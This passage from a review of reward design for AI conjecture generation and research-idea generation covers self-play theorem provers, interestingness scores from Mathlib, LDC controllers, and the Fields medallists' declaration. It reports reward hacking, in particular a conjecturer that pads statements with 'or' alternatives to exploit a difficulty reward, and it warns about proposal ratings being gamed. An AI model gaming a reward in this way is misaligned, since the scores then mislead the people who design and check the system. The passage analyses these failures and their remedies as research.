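Two further steps deal with elegance and variety. The first divides the length of each conjecture's shortest proof by the length of its statement, and drops the 20% of conjectures with the lowest ratios. This removes long, complicated statements that have short proofs. The second reweights the remaining conjectures so that the mixture resembles the unproved statements in the training dataset. If 90% of the conjectures concern algebra but only 60% of the unproved statements do, the algebra conjectures count for less. Dong and Ma added this step because a reward that scores each conjecture separately could lead the conjecturer to repeat one kind of statement. The step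 also keeps the conjecturer close to the topics of statements that people have already collected.

Over 48 rounds, the system generated 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million proofs. It proved 28.5% of the statements in LeanWorkbook, a large set of formal problems. The previous best result was 13.2%, but it came from a different system, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the conjectures. In a cleaner comparison, where each method started from the same partly trained model, training with conjectures also did better than training on the dataset alone. The 28.5% score is better than it looks because many of the statements can't be proved. Dong and Ma checked 20 unproved statements by hand and found that only seven were provable.

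The conjectures helped because they gave the prover more successes to learn from. At one point in a related run, only 131 of 2.5 million attempts at the dataset's unproved statements succeeded. The prover found proofs for at least 47% of the conjectures.

A conjecture can help train a prover without being interesting. One of Dong and Ma's examples is the claim that the remainder when dividing $x^n - 1$ by $x - 1$ is at most 1. The remainder is always 0, so the claim is true but strangely weak. Dong and Ma think it may still help the model connect algebra with number theory.

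Their extra steps did not fully prevent repetition either. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) reports that the system had problems with mode collapse, and its conjectures concentrated on particular topics even when the starting theorems varied.

Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, model theorems as points in a network, with links between theorems of similar meaning. If the network is well connected, the set of proved theorems grows exponentially even when the conjecturer only moves at random from proved theorems to their neighbors. But the number of theorems is a poor measure of progress, because it includes trivial ones such as sums of large numbers. Chen and Li also note that conjecturers tend to drift toward artificially complex theorems, and propose choosing conjectures that make the whole training set more diverse.

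### Conjectures padded with "or"

A longer experiment showed how a conjecturer can exploit a reward for difficulty. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, trained a prover on 3,323 formal problems. For each problem the prover had not yet solved, a conjecturer proposed a simpler, related one. When its reward depended only on how often the prover succeeded, the conjecturer began to write long conclusions made of alternatives joined by "or". The share of such conclusions rose from below 10% to more than 80%, and the average conclusion became nearly ten times as long as in the original problems.

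Joining a true claim to false ones with "or" can make a statement harder to prove without adding any mathematical content. Suppose a conjecture is that at least one of eight claims is true, and only one is. A prover that picks a claim at random and tries to prove it will succeed at most one time in eight, which is the range that the reward favors.

Bailey and colleagues' remedy is a third model, the Guide, which scores each conjecture for its relevance to the unsolved problem and for how clearly and simply it is stated. With $s$ for the prover's success rate on the conjecture, the reward is

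$$R = R_{\text{solve}} \times R_{\text{guide}}, \qquad R_{\text{solve}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s \text{ is among the highest 30\%} \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A convoluted conjecture that the prover solves once in eight attempts has an $R_{\text{solve}}$ of 0.875. If the Guide scores it 0.2, its reward is 0.18. A clean conjecture that the prover solves three times in eight, with a Guide score of 0.9, has a reward of 0.56.

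With the Guide, the conjectures stayed about as long and as simple as the original problems. The Guide's benefit to the prover was much smaller. Bailey and colleagues estimated that the prover would eventually solve 67.1% of problems with the Guide and 65.5% without it. They advise caution about differences below 1.1 points, so this 1.6-point gap is only modest evidence that the Guide helps the prover.

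Tying each conjecture to an unsolved problem seems to have mattered more. With both this link and the Guide removed, the conjecturer still produced plenty of difficult problems, but the prover did no better than with ordinary reinforcement learning. The full method did best, eventually solving almost 10% of the 1,346 problems that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved.

The conjecturer's learning also depended on how varied the prover's attempts were. Under one common training algorithm, these attempts became nearly identical, so the prover solved each conjecture either every time or never. The conjecturer received no reward in either case and stopped learning.

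The Guide was a frozen copy of the same 7-billion-parameter model. After a long trial run, the researchers read the conjectures and rewrote the Guide's instructions to penalize the flaws they found. If the conjecturer started producing conjectures with a new kind of flaw, people would have to revise the instructions again.

### What mathematicians single out

A conjecture that is useful for training a prover still may not interest mathematicians. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) tries to discover a reward for interest automatically. It searches for a program that scores each new concept or theorem, given what the system already knows, and keeps the program whose scores lead to the most reward over time from a separate, external measure. The difficulty is then choosing that external measure. According to Gangloff, the measure used was the production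 of concepts.

Gangloff instead studied which theorems people pick out. Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, offers three records of such choices: the results that contributors mark as the main ones in a file, the theorems on four curated lists, and the theorems that have names. Gangloff described each theorem by features such as the length of its statement and proof, the depth of the chain of results beneath it, and its novelty relative to earlier results. The predicted interest of theorem $x$ is a weighted sum of these features,

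$$I(x) = \sum_k w_k\, \varphi_k(x)$$

where $\varphi_k$ is a feature and $w_k$ its weight. The table gives the chance that each method ranks a theorem people singled out above another theorem from the same subfield. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof length relative to statement length | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| How much later proofs use the theorem | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
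| All features known once the proof exists | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Judge reading the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Features and judge together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

A reward based on these features could be computed without waiting for other people to use a theorem, because the features are available as soon as the theorem has a proof, and adding data on later use did not improve the predictions. One set of weights also kept 91% to 99% of the predictive signal for all three kinds of choice, so a designer may not need a separate reward for each audience.

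The first row shows why a single feature isn't enough. A theorem with a short statement and a long proof is more likely than average to interest people, but some routine calculations also fit that description, such as a proof of the ten-millionth digit of π. Some interesting theorems also have short proofs; Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes only a few lines.

The best method scored 0.813, which would still leave a lot of sorting to do. If a main result were ranked among 1,000 ordinary theorems from its subfield, on average 187 of them would rank above it. The features did much worse on informal papers, where the statement alone scored 0.529.

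Gangloff tested these scores only for ranking theorems that people had written. A model trained to raise them would find theorems that score well without being interesting, and another of Gangloff's experiments suggests that these would include special cases of existing theorems. For 1,467 theorems that people had singled out, a language model wrote dull variants, such as special cases and weaker versions. After Gangloff removed the features that gave away which theorem the surrounding file was leading up to, the remaining features ranked the original theorem first in 33% of cases, compared with 21% for guessing. When Gangloff fitted the weights without any special cases among the variants, the resulting scores ranked special cases above the originals, and a conjecturer could generate special cases without limit.

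New definitions are even harder to reward. Features known when a definition was new predicted whether Mathlib's contributors would mark it as important, but with a score of only 0.609, compared with 0.677 for later use. People seem to value a definition for the theorems it makes possible, which don't exist yet when someone proposes it.

### Three scores for one idea

Delay is an even bigger problem for research ideas, because nobody knows whether an idea is right until someone has done the experiment. Instead of waiting for experiments, Li, Jing and colleagues (2024), in *LDC*, trained three reward models to predict an idea's scores for novelty, feasibility with available resources, and effectiveness, meaning how likely it is to achieve its aim.

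The training data were 3,271 machine learning papers with their peer reviews. Reviewers had rated novelty for the 2023 papers only, and nobody had rated feasibility or effectiveness, so the team used Llama 3 to infer the missing scores from the papers and reviews. On 90 new ideas, the resulting reward models' scores correlated fairly well with experts' scores, at 0.83 for feasibility and 0.74 for novelty. The experts also agreed least with one another on novelty.

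Rather than combine the three scores into one reward, Li, Jing and colleagues trained a separate controller for each. A controller is a set of learned weights that shifts the model's internal activations. If $M$ stands for those activations, the adjusted version is

$$M' = M + \epsilon_n W_n M + \epsilon_f W_f M + \epsilon_e W_e M$$

where $W_n$, $W_f$ and $W_e$ are the controllers for novelty, feasibility and effectiveness, and each $\epsilon$ sets how strongly one of them acts. A user can change these strengths after training. A small additional network can also change them from sentence to sentence, stressing novelty in the description of the method and feasibility in the plan for the experiment. This partly avoids a limitation of GRPO, which gives a fresh premise and a botched ending the same advantage.

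The table shows scores for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model after reinforcement learning. GPT-4 gave the scores after reading related papers.

| Controllers in use | Novelty | Feasibility | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Novelty | 6.3 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| Feasibility | 5.1 | 6.8 | 5.3 |
| All three, fixed strengths | 5.9 | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| All three, adjusted by sentence | 6.2 | 6.4 | 6.3 |

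Using one controller raised the score it targeted and lowered the other. In a further test, raising the novelty controller's strength from 1 to 4 increased novelty from 6.4 to 7.3 and reduced feasibility from 6.1 to 4.9. Raising it only from 1 to 2 reduced feasibility to 5.8 without increasing novelty.

*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which breaks published research down into steps, says this test confirms an "inevitable innovation-feasibility trade-off". The table doesn't show that the trade-off is inevitable. With all three controllers, the model scored higher on both novelty and feasibility than it did with none, so it had room to improve both. Progressively strengthening one controller shows only the effect of that controller, just as the combinatorial creativity experiments could not separate a limit of the task from a limit of the models.

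Fifteen experts also rated ideas for 30 of the papers. They gave the model with all three controllers 5.7 for novelty and 6.4 for feasibility, compared with 5.2 and 5.7 for the model with none. Nobody carried out the ideas, so these ratings are only opinions about proposals.

Replacing the experts with a language model judge could change the balance between the scores. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that reviews written by language models focus on technical validity and place less emphasis on novelty than expert reviews do. This would add to any bias the judge already has toward familiar text. The same paper compares the whole distribution of models' ideas with that of published human research, so its results are relevant to diversity as well as novelty.

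### After the experiment

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Chenglei Si and colleagues tested how well reviewers' opinions of research ideas match their scores for the completed projects. Earlier studies had found that, in some settings, reviewers judged language models' ideas to be more novel than those of human experts. In the 2025 study, 43 expert researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea written by either an expert or a language model, and reviewers then scored the completed projects.

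Scores for the models' ideas fell significantly more than scores for the experts' ideas on every measure, including novelty, excitement and effectiveness. This erased the models' earlier lead, and the experts' ideas scored higher on many measures. Random assignment makes the comparison more convincing, because the researchers couldn't choose the ideas they expected to work.

Effectiveness scores unsurprisingly fell once there were results to look at. The fall in novelty scores is odder, because running an experiment doesn't change what people had published before it. Perhaps a proposal can sound original because it combines terms in an unusual way, and the finished project then shows how much of it is standard practice.

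Because of this gap, a reward model trained on ratings of proposals can reinforce the wrong ideas. Suppose one idea is rated 7 as a proposal but deserves 5 once someone has tried it, while another deserves 6 both times. Training on the proposal ratings would favor the first idea, even though the second is better. The more strongly a policy is optimized for those ratings, the more it will favor proposals that sound better than they are.

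The models in the study are now old, so its rankings are weak evidence about the ideas of current systems. But the weakness it found in reviewers' early ratings would matter even for a much better model, because training on those ratings would still reward whatever the reviewers overrate.

Rewarding only completed projects would avoid this, but would take much more work. If a project takes an expert two weeks, a group of eight ideas takes 16 weeks of work and provides one small update. This approach is practical mainly where a computer can do the whole experiment, as in the search for better bounds. Elsewhere, a designer could periodically correct the reward model using a sample of completed projects, and rely on its predictions in between.

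### Solved problems and understanding

Mathematicians have recently questioned whether even a correct solution to a famous problem is the right thing to reward. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, September 11, 2026) contains a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics. Howlett reported in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems a week earlier.

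The Fields medallists accept that language models can now solve major open problems, but they object to AI companies using such problems as a benchmark. Yicai (第一财经), a Chinese business outlet, reports in *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026) that they see solving problems as both a tool for reaching conceptual understanding and a proxy for it. Solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy because people could rarely do it without finding a new method or concept. Others then explained and simplified the work until students could learn it. The declaration warns that producing true-or-false verdicts ever faster may destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop. It also criticizes companies for announcing some solutions too hastily to identify the new ideas or credit earlier work.

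In reward-design terms, the medallists are describing a measure that worked until someone optimized it. A verifier can confirm that a proof is valid, but it gives the same reward to a proof that introduces a powerful new concept and to one that nobody can learn from.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that the objections "will not age well". Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that standards of understanding have always changed. Mathematicians came to accept computer-assisted proofs and the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Interpreting what an AI system produces may also take many people, and Nguyen doesn't think that is necessarily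 a fault. More than 7,000 people had signed the declaration by September 18, though Tim Gowers, also a Fields medallist, published his reasons for not signing.

Both sides treat understanding as the goal but disagree about whether it can safely come after the solution. A 2026 case gives each side some support. An internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, and a group of mathematicians then checked the counterexample and worked out why it succeeds. According to Gangloff, the ideas behind it were already in the literature, but nobody had combined them in this way. People did gain understanding from a machine's solution, as Nguyen would expect. But it took further work by experts, and a reward for valid counterexamples would have been just as high if they had learned nothing.
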